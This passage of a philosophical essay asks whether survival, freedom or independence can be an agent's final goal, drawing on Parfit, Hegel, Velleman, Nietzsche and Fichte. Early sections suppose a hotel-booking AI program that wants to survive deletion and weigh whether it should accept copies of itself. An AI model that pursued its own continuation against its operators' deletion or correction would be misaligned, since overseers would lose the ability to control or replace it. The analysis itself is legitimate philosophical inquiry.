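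| Memory and character | Continue in both towns | Continue in spring | Mostly continue | Continue in the other town, without the last day |

Identifying the self with the hardware gives the strangest result, because the computer survives the deletion unharmed. Hardly anyone who wanted the program to survive would be satisfied with an empty computer. We could require the computer to keep running the same program, but then we would need to say what makes a program the same. Hardware can also change gradually, as living bodies do, and a technician who replaced one part a month would eventually replace the whole computer.

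Code is more precise, perhaps too precise. If the code must stay exactly the same, correcting a spelling mistake in the program's greeting destroys the self. If small changes are allowed, we need to say how small. Code can also survive for a thousand years on a disk in a drawer without running, which resembles the offer of forty years in a dreamless coma. An agent that wanted more than this would have to include running in its goal, perhaps for some minimum time.

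In the table, code and goals survive or fail together, but one can survive without the other. The spelling correction changes the code but not the goals. Engineers could also rewrite the entire program in another programming language and give the new version the same goals.

Bostrom argues that keeping one's final goals is in a sense a more fundamental instrumental aim than survival, which is a reason to take goals seriously as a candidate for the surviving self. The hotel program has a reason to prefer a successor that will keep the rooms full over continuing to run with a different goal. Bostrom also imagines advanced software agents that swap memories, download skills and rebuild their personalities. A population of them would be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. For some purposes, he suggests, it might be better to tell such agents apart by their final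 values than by their bodies or memories, in which case continuity of goals would be a key part of survival.

This works for the hotel program because "keep the rooms full" has content of its own, but it doesn't work for an agent whose only final goal is to survive. If its self is whatever has its goals, and its only goal is that its self survive, then it wants something with that same goal to continue to exist, which is G again. Such an agent can identify itself by its hardware, code or memories, but not by its goals alone. If it has another final goal, the definition is no longer circular, though its "survival" may then mean only protecting that goal.

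### Copies and what matters in survival

Memory and character probably come closest to what most people care about in their own survival. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that records the state of all his cells on Earth, destroys his body, and has an exact replica built on Mars, with the same memories and character. He argued that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. In another case, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both resulting people seem to remember his life and have his character. They can't both be him, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be him. Yet if only one transplant had succeeded, we would probably say that he had survived. Parfit found it hard to believe that the success of the second transplant could make the outcome as bad as death.

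Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and traits. A person of eighty may remember nothing of being eight, but she remembers being seventy, and at seventy she remembered being sixty. Parfit suggested that for the links to be strong enough, there should be at least half as many direct connections from one day to the next as nearly every actual person has.

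Whether an agent accepts this conclusion makes a practical difference. Suppose the hotel program has a 90% chance of lasting the year. Its engineers offer to run a copy in the other town, and the copy would have its own independent 90% chance.

| What the program wants at the end of the year | Without the copy | With the copy | Accept the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basement computer is still running it | 90% | 90% | Indifferent |
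| At least one continuation of it is running | 90% | 99% | Yes |
| Exactly one continuation of it is running | 90% | 18% | No |

All three goals are definite, and each could reasonably be called survival. Parfit's argument favours the goal of having at least one continuation. But it concerns what we have reason to care about, and an agent could understand it perfectly and still want only to keep running on the computer in the basement. Parfit would say that such an agent cares about the wrong thing, not that its goal is meaningless.

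Psychological continuity also raises a problem of degree. The engineers could change the program's character in a thousand small steps, each no larger than the changes a person goes through in a day, until the result had nothing in common with the original, even though the overlapping chain was never broken. An agent that found this unacceptable could value direct similarity as well, and count a successor with half of its memories and traits as half a success. It would then need a way to measure degrees of survival, though not a sharp line between surviving and not surviving.

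An agent can't solve all these problems simply by choosing its own account of itself. If the choice were completely free, the hotel program could respond to the threat of deletion by deciding that its self was the brass number on the hotel's front door, and it would then be almost certain to survive. But the program would have changed its goal, not achieved the old one. An agent that wants to survive must therefore already care about one kind of continuation rather than another.

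## Whether a will can have itself as its object

An agent that wants above all to govern itself needs an account of what that involves, which may be even harder to give than an account of what should survive when an agent wants to survive. Governing oneself means making decisions, and a decision has to be about something. If a person wants only to decide freely, it isn't clear what she should decide. Wanting of this kind is *reflexive willing*, in which the will's object is its own freedom or continuation.

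### Aquinas on seeing and willing

Aquinas argues in the *Summa Theologica* that nobody's last end can be an act of willing. He agrees with an objector that a last end may be an action, but only if it is something a person does because she wills it, such as walking or speaking. He argues that the first thing anyone wants can't be an act of willing, just as the first thing anyone sees can't be an act of seeing, because every act of seeing is directed at something visible.

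The comparison isn't exact. Nobody sees an act of seeing, since even in a mirror people see their eyes and not their sight. But people do want to want things. A rower who has lost interest in training may wish she still wanted to train. Aquinas accepts this. Later in the same question, an objector argues that a person can will something, will to will it, and so on without limit, so there is no last end. Aquinas replies that the extra layers don't affect the end. Whether the rower wants to train or only wants to want to, her wishes are about training. So Aquinas's claim is that a chain of wanting to want must start from something other than wanting.

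This is right about an act of will whose only object is that same act. If a man resolves only to make that very resolution, he has nothing to carry out. His resolution has the same defect as the goal G, "that I go on pursuing G".

The claim less clearly holds when someone wants a different act of will. Unlike seeing, wanting can be directed at something that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a man retires, finds that nothing interests him, and wants to care about something again, whatever it may be. He wants a future want without yet having any object in mind for it. His goal is still definite, since he achieves it if he becomes absorbed in beekeeping and fails if nothing ever interests him again.

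Aquinas could answer that caring about something can't be the man's last end, because once he cares about his bees he will want something further, such as for them to get through the winter. That is true by Aquinas's demanding standard for a last end. But caring about something can be the man's final goal in the weaker sense that he wants it for its own sake. Still, caring can't be the only thing he cares about, because his caring would then have no object.

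### Hunting for "the quarry"

Velleman (1996) argues more generally, in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, that any activity with a formal object must also have a substantive one. "The quarry" in hunting and "winning" in chess are only formal objects. A substantive object can be stated without using the idea of being the activity's object. Someone who asks only "What is the answer?" hasn't yet asked a question, and a hunter told only to find "the quarry" still needs to know whether she is after deer or rabbits.

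He uses this to criticise some accounts of practical reasoning, meaning reasoning about what to do. Suppose we say that practical reasoning aims at rational action, and that rational action is whatever competent practical reasoning would produce. Competence is a disposition to succeed, so we need to know what counts as success, but we have only said that success is rational action. The definitions are circular, and someone who knew nothing else could not use them to choose between two jobs.

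Velleman thinks Immanuel Kant may have found a way around this. On his reading, Kant uses the concept of a reason only to exclude considerations, so we may act on any consideration unless its being a reason would involve a contradiction. This rule has some content, but it doesn't settle which of the permitted considerations to act on, just as a hunter who may hunt anything that could be a quarry still has to choose an animal.

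The same test applies to freedom. "I want to decide for myself" is merely formal if deciding for oneself means doing whatever counts as being free. It is substantive if it describes a condition we could recognise independently, such as no longer needing one's father's permission to marry. The goal is then definite, though it may still leave most of a person's choices open.

### Hegel's three steps

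In section 27 of *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1820), G. W. F. Hegel writes of "the free will which wills the free will", a phrase that sounds purely formal. Meyer's *Hegel on Free Will* (2024) explains the sections that lead up to it. In sections 5 to 7, Hegel describes three aspects of willing, which are easiest to follow as steps.

The first is withdrawal. A woman who is hungry, tired and eager for a promotion can step back from each of these desires and treat it as something she may or may not act on. To do this she has to be aware of herself as the person who has the desires, so Meyer takes Hegel to hold that only a self-conscious being can have a will.

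The second step is to commit to some content. Hegel's students recorded him as saying, "I do not merely will – I will something." If the woman decides to work late for the promotion, she gives up her evening at home. Every decision rules out others, so committing seems to take away the openness she gained by withdrawing.

Hegel's third step is to remain oneself in the commitment, or to be "with oneself" in it. As Meyer explains, working late doesn't confine the woman, because she chose it herself and could have chosen otherwise. Hegel's own example, again from lecture notes, is friendship and love. Friends willingly limit themselves for each other's sake and find themselves in this limitation.

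Hegel thinks it is a mistake to treat the first step as the whole of freedom. In his remarks on section 5 he calls this the freedom of the void. In religion it can lead to contemplation without content, and in politics it leads to destruction, because every institution is one definite arrangement among many and so looks like a restriction. He is thinking of the Terror during the French Revolution, when people who said they wanted equality could not tolerate any actual arrangement for achieving it. A woman who wanted only to avoid being tied down would have a similar problem, because she would have to refuse the promotion and also leave her present job.

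Choosing among one's desires isn't enough for Hegel either. He calls this the arbitrary will. A hungry man can choose whether to eat, but he did not choose to be hungry, so the options come from something other than his will. He could adopt a principle, such as always doing whatever satisfies him most. But he would have to choose that principle over others, and Meyer points out that this choice would be just as arbitrary.

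Someone might reasonably object that eating because one is hungry is no loss of freedom. Hegel doesn't want people to suppress desires like hunger, and Meyer notes that they remain part of the free will in Hegel's account. But Hegel claims that a person is fully free only if some of what she wills comes from her freedom itself, so he has to explain how freedom could produce any content.

### How institutions supply content

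Meyer proposes that the content consists of rules that people make for themselves, and that hold for many people, times and situations. This is more than a choice between flavours of ice cream, but it leaves the content largely open. A village could make a rule that everyone fishes on Fridays or a rule that nobody does, and either would be general and made by the villagers themselves. Meyer acknowledges that his proposal doesn't determine which rules are legitimate, and says that Hegel answers this in the rest of the book.

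Patten, in *The Reciprocity Thesis in Kant and Hegel*, finds more content in Hegel's formula. He starts from an objection to the idea that freedom means acting on one's own reason alone. Suppose we ask a woman why she acted as she did, and she mentions a desire or an authority. We can then ask why she takes that as a reason, and so on. If she stops somewhere, she is relying on something she hasn't examined, so she isn't fully free. If she never stops, she never acts. Either way, it seems no free agent could exist.

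Patten argues that Hegel can stop the regress at the goal of being free. The woman would not examine her desires in this way unless she already cared about not being ruled by them. She can leave this goal unexamined without becoming less free, because it makes examining her other goals worthwhile.

We can then ask what a person needs in order to become free and stay free. Patten finds several answers in Hegel:

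- She needs certain abilities, such as the imagination to picture a different life and the self-discipline to act against a strong desire. People are not born with these and acquire them through education and upbringing.
- She needs other people to recognise her as free. She can't force them to do this, and the recognition has to be mutual.
- Such a community is fragile, so it lasts only if its members are committed to its main institutions. For Hegel these are the family, civil society (which includes work and the market) and the state.

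The goal of being free therefore gives a person reasons to do specific things, such as looking after her children and keeping her contracts. (Johann Gottlieb Fichte had tried to give independence definite content about twenty years earlier.) *Institutional Turn in Hegel's Philosophy of Right* adds that citizens legitimate the institutions through their actions, and the institutions in turn can secure the citizens' freedom. This causal loop is harmless, as when a town's schools teach a girl to think for herself and she votes to fund them thirty years later.

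One part of the account does refer back to itself. According to Patten, Hegel thinks that nobody can be free without valuing freedom, so a person who wants to be free also wants to want to be free. But this is only part of her goal. Similarly, a couple may want a marriage in which both of them want to be married. Their goal refers to itself, but they know that it also involves living together and sharing their money.

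So Hegel's formula can refer to something definite, but it is more doubtful that it gives everyone a reason to support the institutions. Patten recognises that Hegel moves from a concern for one's own freedom to a concern for other people, and he only outlines the argument for this step. Suppose a man secretly cheats on his taxes. His neighbours still recognise him as a free citizen, and the state will survive without his money. If he cares only about his own freedom, it is hard to see what reason he has to pay. He would also need to care about the others' freedom, or about fairness.

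The argument that stops the regress also applies only to people who already care about being free, and even they might reconsider. A woman exhausted by constant self-examination might decide, after careful thought, to join a religious order whose superiors would make most of her decisions. She would be using her freedom to give much of it up, which may be unwise but isn't contradictory.

Commentators disagree about how far all this separates Hegel from Kant. Kant's test for a principle is whether one could will that everyone act on it, and Hegel complained that every principle passes. Patten reports that most recent commentators reject this complaint. For example, a man who plans to get rich by keeping money deposited with him can't also will that everyone do so, because people would stop leaving deposits. *Freedom's Self-Generation (and the Limits of Formalism)* argues that section 22 of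 Hegel's book, which can be read as a criticism of Kant, is better read as criticizing empiricism in a way Kant would agree with. If so, both men thought that freedom must produce its own content, and differed mainly over how.

### Willing a freedom one already has

In *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947), Simone de Beauvoir asks what it could mean to will oneself free. She holds that human beings are free from the start, because no nature or set of ready-made values settles their choices, so it seems contradictory to set out to win something one already has.

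She answers that freedom exists only in what people do with it, so it isn't something they simply have or lack. Nobody can positively will not to be free, but people can fail to will their freedom, through laziness, cowardice or impatience. A man who takes up one thing after another on a whim and stands by none of them still makes choices, but they don't add up to anything he could call his own. To will oneself free is to take up this original freedom deliberately and give it a direction over time, through projects one is prepared to justify and revise.

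This resolves the contradiction because "free" has two meanings in her question, just as people who can already speak their native language can still want to speak it well. It also gives the goal some content. De Beauvoir thinks that a project needs an open future, which other people help to keep open, so a person who wills her own freedom must also will theirs. One of her examples is a colonial administrator who treats a highway as an absolute goal and is willing to sacrifice many local people's lives to build it. He knows exactly what he wants, so his goal doesn't lack content, but he makes the mistake of forgetting that a road is for people to use.

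De Beauvoir also argues that we should want freedom above everything else because it is the source of all value, but this doesn't follow. If all the bread in a village comes from one oven, the villagers have good reason to look after the oven, but only because they want bread. Being the source of other valuable things would likewise make freedom important as a means, but she would need a further argument to show that it is the highest end.

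### Whether choice can matter on its own

In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), Charles Taylor argues that choice could not be the source of all value. He is responding to the view that what matters is choosing one's own life, whatever one chooses. He replies that a person can't make something significant just by deciding that it is. If someone told us that the most significant thing she could do was wiggle her toes in warm mud, we would not understand her unless she explained further, perhaps by saying that the mud was sacred.

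He then argues that choice matters only if some things matter whether or not anyone chooses them. We admire people who choose their own lives because some of the choices they face are important. Choosing steak and fries over poutine for lunch doesn't amount to choosing one's own life. If choosing were the only thing that gave options significance, lunch and marriage would be equally significant, and choosing one's own life would be trivial.

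A defender of choice might reply that a person's other choices could make an option important. Whether she eats lunch matters to a woman who has chosen to go on hunger strike. But it is hard to believe that the hunger strike itself matters only because she chose it. She would probably say that she is protesting against an injustice that would exist even if she had not protested.

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter argues that freedom has non-specific value, meaning value that doesn't depend on the value of any particular thing one is free to do. He is responding to a related view, that freedom is valuable only because those particular things are. Carter accepts that freedom has that kind of value too, but one of his reasons for thinking it has more is that people are ignorant and make mistakes. A student of eighteen doesn't know what she will want at forty, so she benefits from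 having many careers open to her even though she can't tell which one she will need. Money is useful in the same way to someone who doesn't yet know what she will buy. Carter also allows that freedom may have non-specific value for its own sake.

The argument from ignorance is convincing, but it is compatible with Taylor's view because it assumes that something will matter to the student at forty. If she could be certain that nothing ever would, she would have no reason to keep careers open. Carter's other suggestion, that freedom is valuable for its own sake, would conflict with Taylor's view only if freedom were the only thing of value. Suppose one prisoner may spend the day counting the tiles on any of three walls, and another may choose from three hundred. The second prisoner's extra options may be worth something, but it is hard to believe that they are worth much.

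Carter therefore gives good reason to think that freedom can be one final goal among several. Such a goal can also rank options, if we can count or measure them. That isn't easy, since taking the nine o'clock train to Lisbon and taking the five past nine could count as two options or one. Designers of option-seeking artificial agents have to settle such questions.

### Nietzsche's will to overcome resistance

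Reginster (2007), in *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, describes a kind of reflexive willing that requires other desires from the start. He begins with Arthur Schopenhauer's view that bored people have satisfied their particular desires but still desire to desire, like the retired man who wants to care about something. Reginster thinks this is not quite right. A prisoner who badly wants to get out can still be bored because he can do nothing about it. A clerk with plenty of easy work can be bored too. Reginster concludes that boredom frustrates a desire for challenging activity.

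Reginster argues that this desire is what Friedrich Nietzsche called the will to power, and he takes its object to be the activity of overcoming resistance. Resistance alone would not satisfy the desire, since someone who always failed would be frustrated, and neither would having no resistance left. Many readers instead take Nietzsche to mean a desire to dominate. But a person who wanted only to dominate would be delighted if everyone submitted at once, whereas Nietzsche says that the will to power looks for opponents.

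The will to power has no determinate content by itself. A difficult puzzle, for example, offers resistance only to someone who is trying to solve it. Reginster therefore describes the will to power as a second-order desire, one whose object includes another desire. Once an agent has that other desire, the will to power can guide her choices. Suppose a climber wants to reach a summit by one of three routes. We measure the resistance she overcomes by the difficulty of the route, and count it as zero if she fails.

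| Route | Difficulty | Chance of success | Expected difficulty overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Ridge | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| North face | 10 | 10% | 1 |

A climber should take the footpath if she wants only to reach the summit, but the ridge if she wants above all to overcome resistance.

The will to power is satisfied only if the climber wants the summit, meets resistance on the way, and overcomes it. But once she reaches the summit, there is nothing left to overcome, so her success has removed one of the conditions of her satisfaction. Reginster calls this the paradox of the will to power. She can't solve it by repeating the same climb, because she has already overcome that resistance, so she needs a new climb, and perhaps a harder one.

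Reginster denies that this makes the will to power self-defeating. The climber gets what she wants while she is on the ridge, but she can't have it permanently, and he thinks Nietzsche regarded this as a feature of a good life. Reginster seems right if the will to power is a goal that she has to satisfy again and again. It could not be a last end in Aquinas's sense, because it always leaves something more to want.

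The will to power has a further problem if it dominates the desires it depends on. Suppose a doctor who has spent ten years looking for a cure for a disease learns that a rival has found it. She should be glad if she wants the disease cured, but if she wants to overcome resistance, she has lost the problem she was struggling with. Most people would feel some of both. But if she felt only disappointment, we might doubt that she had really wanted the cure. Reginster makes a similar point about competitive games, where people who don't care about winning aren't really playing. So an agent that wants power must also want other things sincerely, and must sometimes want them enough to be glad when the struggle is over.

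It may matter what those other things are. Under Reginster's conditions, a person could satisfy the will to power by solving harder and harder crosswords. In *Fugitive Pleasure and the Meaningful Life*, Katsafanas (2015) argues that the will to power commits us to "higher values", and that without them our happiness can only be fleeting and defective. Higher values make heavy demands on people, arouse powerful emotions and tend to hold communities together, which crosswords seldom do. If Katsafanas is right, even less of a good life's content can come from the will to power itself.

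### Autonomy as the aim of action

Velleman, by contrast, thinks autonomy is the constitutive aim of action in the full sense, as checkmate is of chess, but denies that it is one of the agent's ends.

Velleman compares two ways of catching a glass. In the first, a child knocks a glass off the table and your hand shoots out before you know what is happening. In the second, an older child holds up the glass and calls out, "Here, catch!" Your hand moves towards the same goal both times, but only the second catch is fully an action. In the first case, Velleman says, something directed your hand at the glass, but you didn't, because you lacked conscious control. He suggests that nobody can consciously control her behaviour without aiming to, and that this aim is autonomy.

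He describes how the aim could work. You are inclined to be in conscious control of what you do next, and this inclination holds you back until you accept that you are going to do some particular thing. Once you accept that you will catch a glass, for example, knowing that you will catch it leads you to do so, because the same inclination moves you to do what you expected to do and so be in control.

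Velleman argues that the aim of autonomy can't be an end. An end is something an agent has in view as a possible object of her actions, so only someone who is already an agent can have one. If we needed autonomy as an end in order to become agents, we would have to be agents first. He avoids this constitutive circle by placing the aim below the level of action. Taking control of your hand is something you do, but it isn't a further action that you must also take control of. He compares this to a company, where the managers' activity makes the work a corporate enterprise but isn't itself another enterprise.

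This aim passes Velleman's own test, because we can say what conscious control is without defining it as the aim of action. It also leaves room for other goals, since wanting to be in control would not lead you to catch the glass, and you catch it because you don't want it to break. He also suggests that considerations count as reasons for acting because they are relevant to autonomy, though he admits this is only a sketch.

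*Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* reports Philip Clark's objection that if behaviour must be autonomous to count as action, then every action achieves the aim of autonomy, and the aim can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. A reflex would not be a defective action, just as a metal with atomic number 82 isn't defective gold, because it isn't gold at all. Velleman could answer that control comes in degrees, since he is describing full-blooded action and accepts that there are marginal cases. Some actions could then be better than others as actions, but he would still have to explain why a carefully controlled murder is a bad one. In *Alien Attributions and the Possibility of Missing the Mark*, Flummer argues that Clark's objection also works against what Flummer describes as Velleman's newer view.

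Even if Velleman is right, it doesn't follow that every agent wants autonomy for its own sake. Once she is an agent, a person can also have autonomy as an end. A sleepwalker who has woken up in the street may want to control what she does at night, both for its own sake and for her safety. But conscious control is much less than sovereignty. A man who enlists in the army after a month's thought is in full control when he signs the papers, even though he is agreeing to follow orders for the next six years.

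## Independence as a final end in Fichte

Velleman places the aim of autonomy below the level of the ends people pursue. Johann Gottlieb Fichte (1762–1814), a German philosopher who saw himself as carrying on Kant's work, made it the highest of those ends. In the *System of Ethics* (1798), he argues that the final end of every rational being is absolute independence, which he also calls self-sufficiency. Gottlieb (2018) reports in *Fichte's Ethics* that the English philosopher G. E. Moore thought nobody had tried more thoroughly to build a complete ethics on freedom alone, but complained that Fichte had shown that we must have some duty without saying what it is.

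### From the "I" to independence

Wood, in *Fichte’s Deduction of the Moral Principle*, reconstructs Fichte's argument, which starts with an exercise. Think of the wall in front of you, and then think of whoever is thinking of the wall. You have now found what Fichte calls the I. It differs from the wall because here the thinker and the thing thought of are the same. Fichte then argues roughly as follows:

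1. The I is an act in which the subject and the object are one and the same.
2. Every act of thinking has an object that is distinct from that act.
3. An object is something real, which exists independently of the thinking and limits it.
4. So the I must be something real that acts on itself, or determines itself.
5. To determine oneself in this way is to will, so the I finds itself as a will.

A will that determines itself needs a standard for doing so. If an outside cause or chance settled what a person did, she would not be determining herself. Fichte concludes that the standard must come from within the will.

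Fichte compares the will to a compressed steel spring. A hand presses the spring down, but the push back comes from the spring, and if the spring were conscious, it would will to push back. The comparison is deliberately incomplete, because steel has to push back by its nature, whereas nothing in the I's nature settles in advance what the I will do. So Fichte sets aside everything particular about a person, such as her appetites and circumstances, and asks what remains. His answer is a "tendency to self-activity for self-activity's sake". When she becomes aware of this tendency, it appears to her as a law that she should always use her freedom in accordance with the idea of self-sufficiency.

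The weakest step is the one from how a person wills to what she should will. A woman who decides for herself to train as a plumber determines herself, but her end is to become a plumber. Fichte would answer that if plumbing supplied the standard, something outside her would be determining her. But she can see for herself that people need working pipes, and acting on a reason one has understood is hardly a kind of subjection. So Fichte has not shown that she must also aim at self-determination. (Whether anyone has to care about being an agent in the first place is a further dispute.)

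Wood stresses that even if the argument works, it yields a purely formal principle, from which nothing follows about what to do. The woman learns no more from "self-activity for self-activity's sake" than she would from "that I go on pursuing G." Fichte knew this and spends the rest of the book trying to supply the content.

### An end that nobody can reach

Fichte's descriptions of absolute independence do little to clarify it. He writes that the world must become for me what my body is. He also says that the ultimate goal of finite reason is the complete annihilation of the individual, who would merge with pure reason or with God, and that the mystics' mistake was to think that this could happen at some point in time.

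Ware (2017) reports in *Fichte's Normative Ethics* that Wood (2016) considers independence, as a final end, necessarily indeterminate. Wood thinks no version of it could be used to calculate which action is best. According to Wood, Fichte never claims that an action is right because it maximises independence. Hegel brought a similar charge of emptiness against Kant.

The complaint that the end is unclear differs from the complaint that nobody can reach it. An agent can use an unreachable end to rank options, just as 7 is larger than 5 even though there is no largest number.

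In *Fichte's Ethics* (2018), Michelle Kosch similarly argues that Fichte needs only a way to tell which of two situations involves more independence, not a picture of life without any limits.

### Kosch's two kinds of independence

Kosch distinguishes formal from material independence. A person has *formal independence* to the extent that she sets her ends by rational reflection rather than simply following authority, tradition or desire. She must also reflect until she reaches a firm conviction, and then act because of it.

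*Material independence* concerns what a person's actions bring about. It is freedom from the constraints that other people and nature place on what rational agents can do. An action is materially right if it belongs to a series of actions that would, at its limit, remove every such constraint. A farmer who drains a swamp because his priest told him to may do the materially right thing in the wrong way. Another farmer may reflect carefully but still do the materially wrong thing by draining the wrong field.

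Some limits have to stay, because nobody could be an I without them. Baur (2020), in a review also titled *Fichte's ethics*, explains that Kosch uses these limits to give the end of independence its content. An I must have a body, be able to think, and be one individual among others. So people have duties to look after and develop physical and mental powers, both their own and other people's, and to coordinate their activities so that they don't get in one another's way.

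In a 2015 article that Ware quotes, Kosch describes the end as "broadening the scope of possible rational plans of action". We can do this by making people more likely to succeed in the plans they undertake and by making new kinds of plan possible.

Including nature among the obstacles is unusual. Kantians tend to think that interference by other people matters morally in a way that interference by nature does not. Kosch argues that their reasons for objecting to interference by people apply equally to interference by nature. A farmer can't sell her grain if the only road to market is blocked, whether by bandits or by a landslide.

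Kosch also offers an argument that every rational agent should care about material independence. Leffler (2021), in *A Reason to Know*, quotes it in full. In shortened form, it runs as follows:

1. Every rational agent aims to exercise her capacity to set ends rationally.
2. She ought, other things being equal, to aim at whatever is necessary for exercising it.
3. Knowledge of how things work and where they are is necessary, because nobody can pursue an end without some idea how.
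4. An environment secured against powerful, unpredictable forces "uniquely facilitates" getting this knowledge, so anyone who aims at the knowledge ought to aim at such an environment.
5. So every rational agent ought, other things being equal, to aim at such an environment.

Kosch concludes that anyone who values autonomy is committed to valuing basic research and technologies that increase autonomy. The research should be general because people form new and more complex plans over time, and knowledge that serves only today's plans will not be enough. A town that learns how its river behaves can later use this knowledge to build mills nobody has yet planned. Kosch does not think this commitment licenses people to ruin the environment. According to Gottlieb, Kosch claims that Fichte can argue for conservation more strongly than other Kantians or most consequentialists can.

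Leffler doubts the argument's claim that agents must aim to set ends, since a man who steps around a snake forms an intention without having aimed to form one. He also denies its claim that we learn best in secure environments. He grew up near woods with lynx and moose, and he says an occasional tsunami would not have stopped anyone from studying them. It might even have taught people, for example, that birds which usually nest in treetops will nest on the ground when the trees are gone.

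These objections seriously weaken the argument that every agent must have this end, but they do less damage to the end itself. People on a coast with frequent tsunamis may know a lot about birds and still lose their orchards every few years, so they have less material independence than people on a calmer coast.

### Ranking two projects

Suppose a village lies in a valley that floods without warning. The villagers have ten long-term plans, such as planting an orchard or opening a pottery, and because of the floods each plan has only a 50% chance of success. The village can afford either a flood barrier, which would raise each plan's chance to 80%, or a road to the coast, which would make four new plans possible but do nothing about the floods. We can roughly measure independence by multiplying the number of plans by their chance of success.

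| Project | Possible plans | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Flood barrier | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Road | 14 | 50% | 7 |

The village should build the barrier. A grand harvest festival might make the villagers happier than either project, but it would score only 5, so the standard differs from one that maximises happiness. If the road opened up ten new plans instead of four, it would score 10, and the village should build it instead.

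As Gottlieb points out, Fichte uses no such calculation, and one of his examples seems to exclude it. He imagines someone who defends a robbery by claiming that he will put the property to better use than its owner would. Fichte rejects this defence because a person may promote good ends only within her legitimate power, and may never infringe the freedom of others in order to promote them. If the barrier had to stand on a widow's field and she refused to sell, this principle would seem to forbid taking the field.

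Kosch answers that people can make long-term plans only if they can rely on others to leave certain things alone, so a system of rights is itself a means to independence. This is a good reason to have property laws, but it doesn't fully explain Fichte's verdict. A single theft might go unnoticed and leave everyone's confidence in the law intact, and a strict maximiser would then have to approve of the theft.

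### Ware's objections and the derivation of duties

Ware argues that Kosch mistakes a means for the end. When she describes nature as violent, she relies on Fichte's *Vocation of Humankind* (1800), which describes floods, storms and volcanoes that humanity will one day learn to predict and control. But in the same work Fichte calls humankind its own cruellest enemy, and describes navies that cross stormy seas to destroy one another. In the *System of Ethics*, he presents nature as an organic whole with which people interact. He accordingly reinterprets the drive to preserve ourselves as a drive to hold together the parts of nature within us as a whole.

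Ware considers replacing control over nature with freedom from all external limits, including those that people impose. This fits Fichte better but brings back Wood's complaint that the end is too indeterminate. Ware replies that Wood's premise supports only the conclusion that nobody can describe the end *fully*. A partial description may still be possible, and Wood himself says that a society of people who interact freely is about as close as we can come to one. Ware proposes that we progress towards self-sufficiency as we come to agree freely, through continuing discussion, about what to do.

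He calls this a form of perfectionism, the view that ethics is about perfecting something, in this case the whole community of rational beings. In ordinary life, a person should follow her conscience rather than calculate consequences, which Fichte thinks we can't foresee. Only a philosopher who asks why conscience requires what it does needs to refer to a final end.

In *Fichte's Moral Philosophy*, Ware (2020) develops the idea of wholeness. On his reading, Fichte holds that people have one original drive, which reflection splits into a drive for happiness and a "pure" drive for independence. The pure drive is empty because its aim is entirely negative, and it gains content only when a person combines it with her natural desires. In this combination, the natural drive gives up enjoyment as its end, and the pure drive gives up its purity. This reading implies that a person should not try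 to achieve complete independence.

Baur raises a different problem for Kosch. If independence means not feeling limited, people could achieve it by lowering their expectations, as the villagers would if they stopped wanting orchards. Kosch has to say that the floods would still limit them, but Baur argues that Fichte can't accept limits that don't exist for the I itself. This may be a problem for Kosch's interpretation of Fichte, but her answer is sensible in itself, since a girl who has never heard of universities can lack the freedom to attend one.

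Ware's proposal has its own difficulty, because people can agree on almost anything. Rohlf (2024), in *Deriving Duties*, points out that Fichte makes a similar criticism of Kant's test of universal law. Everyone should agree on a duty because it is already a duty for some other reason, not because their possible agreement makes it one. Rohlf uses this point against Wood, who takes Fichte to base moral truth on rational agreement, but it also suggests that agreement can't give the end its content.

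Rohlf finds the content in the conditions of being an I, and so far he agrees with Wood and partly with Kosch. But he denies that Fichte asks which actions would maximise independence. The duties come from asking what an I must have:

- Because she has a body, a person must make it fit for all possible ends of freedom. She may not enjoy it merely for the sake of enjoyment, so an afternoon in a hammock is wrong unless it serves this purpose.
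- Because she is an intellect, she must develop her ability to know things as far as she can.
- Because she is one individual among others, she must respect their rights and discuss moral questions with them, ready to persuade or be persuaded.

Fichte derives further duties from what a person needs to serve as a tool of the moral law. One is the duty to take up a profession, which Rohlf considers the only duty Fichte derives directly from the final end. Fichte does not tell people to choose the profession in which others need them most, and Rohlf takes this as a sign that Fichte distrusted that kind of calculation.

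Rohlf's account makes Fichte's end definite enough to require or forbid many things, but it gives less guidance on how to rank them. For example, a student with one free hour can train her body or her mind, and both are duties. Her profession may help her choose, since a farmer and a scholar need different abilities, but it will not settle every case. With Kosch's standard, she would at least know what to compare, though Kosch may be wrong to attribute that standard to Fichte.

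### Whose independence it is

Fichte's end also seems to conflict with itself. The moral law requires a person to seek unlimited independence, but she must also limit herself to leave room for other individuals. Fichte resolves this by arguing that the end is the independence of reason as such, wherever it occurs. To be an I, a person has to be some individual, but nothing about being an I requires her to be Anna instead of Bruno, so the end that reason sets can't be her independence in particular. As Rohlf explains, Fichte infers that nobody has a rational ground for preferring her own self-sufficiency to anyone else's.

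This changes what a person may do for her own benefit. Suppose a landowner upstream of the village has three plans, each with a 50% chance of success. A wall on his side of the river would make all three certain to succeed, but it would send more water downstream and lower the chance of success of each of the villagers' ten plans from 50% to 30%.

| Expected successes | Landowner | Villagers | Total |
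|---|---|---|---|
| Without the wall | 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| With the wall | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The landowner should build the wall if he wants only his own independence, but not if he wants everyone's. Fichte regards the selfish goal as evil rather than as a lesser version of the right one. He describes evil as a blind drive to make our lawless will reign everywhere.

Fichte also treats a person's survival as a means. In his view, she should regard other people as ends, but herself only as a tool of the moral law. She has a duty to stay alive because she can't carry out the law otherwise, and enjoyment gives her no reason to live or to die. If duty requires her to give up her life, she may not save herself on the ground that she could do more good alive.

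The argument for this conclusion is not convincing. Being a parent requires having some child, not Clara in particular, but it doesn't follow that Clara's parents have no reason to prefer her to other children. Similarly, the landowner can admit that reason as such doesn't single him out and still care most about his own independence. Fichte shows only that the landowner has no special claim if the sole argument for independence is that every rational being has it as an end. He needs some other reason for putting himself first, or he must simply want to.

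An agent that seeks only its own autonomy has a goal as definite as the one Fichte recommends, and the table ranks the landowner's options under either goal. But such an agent can't appeal to Fichte for support, because the complete independence of reason he describes would leave no separate individual to enjoy it.

### Whether the content depends on existing plans

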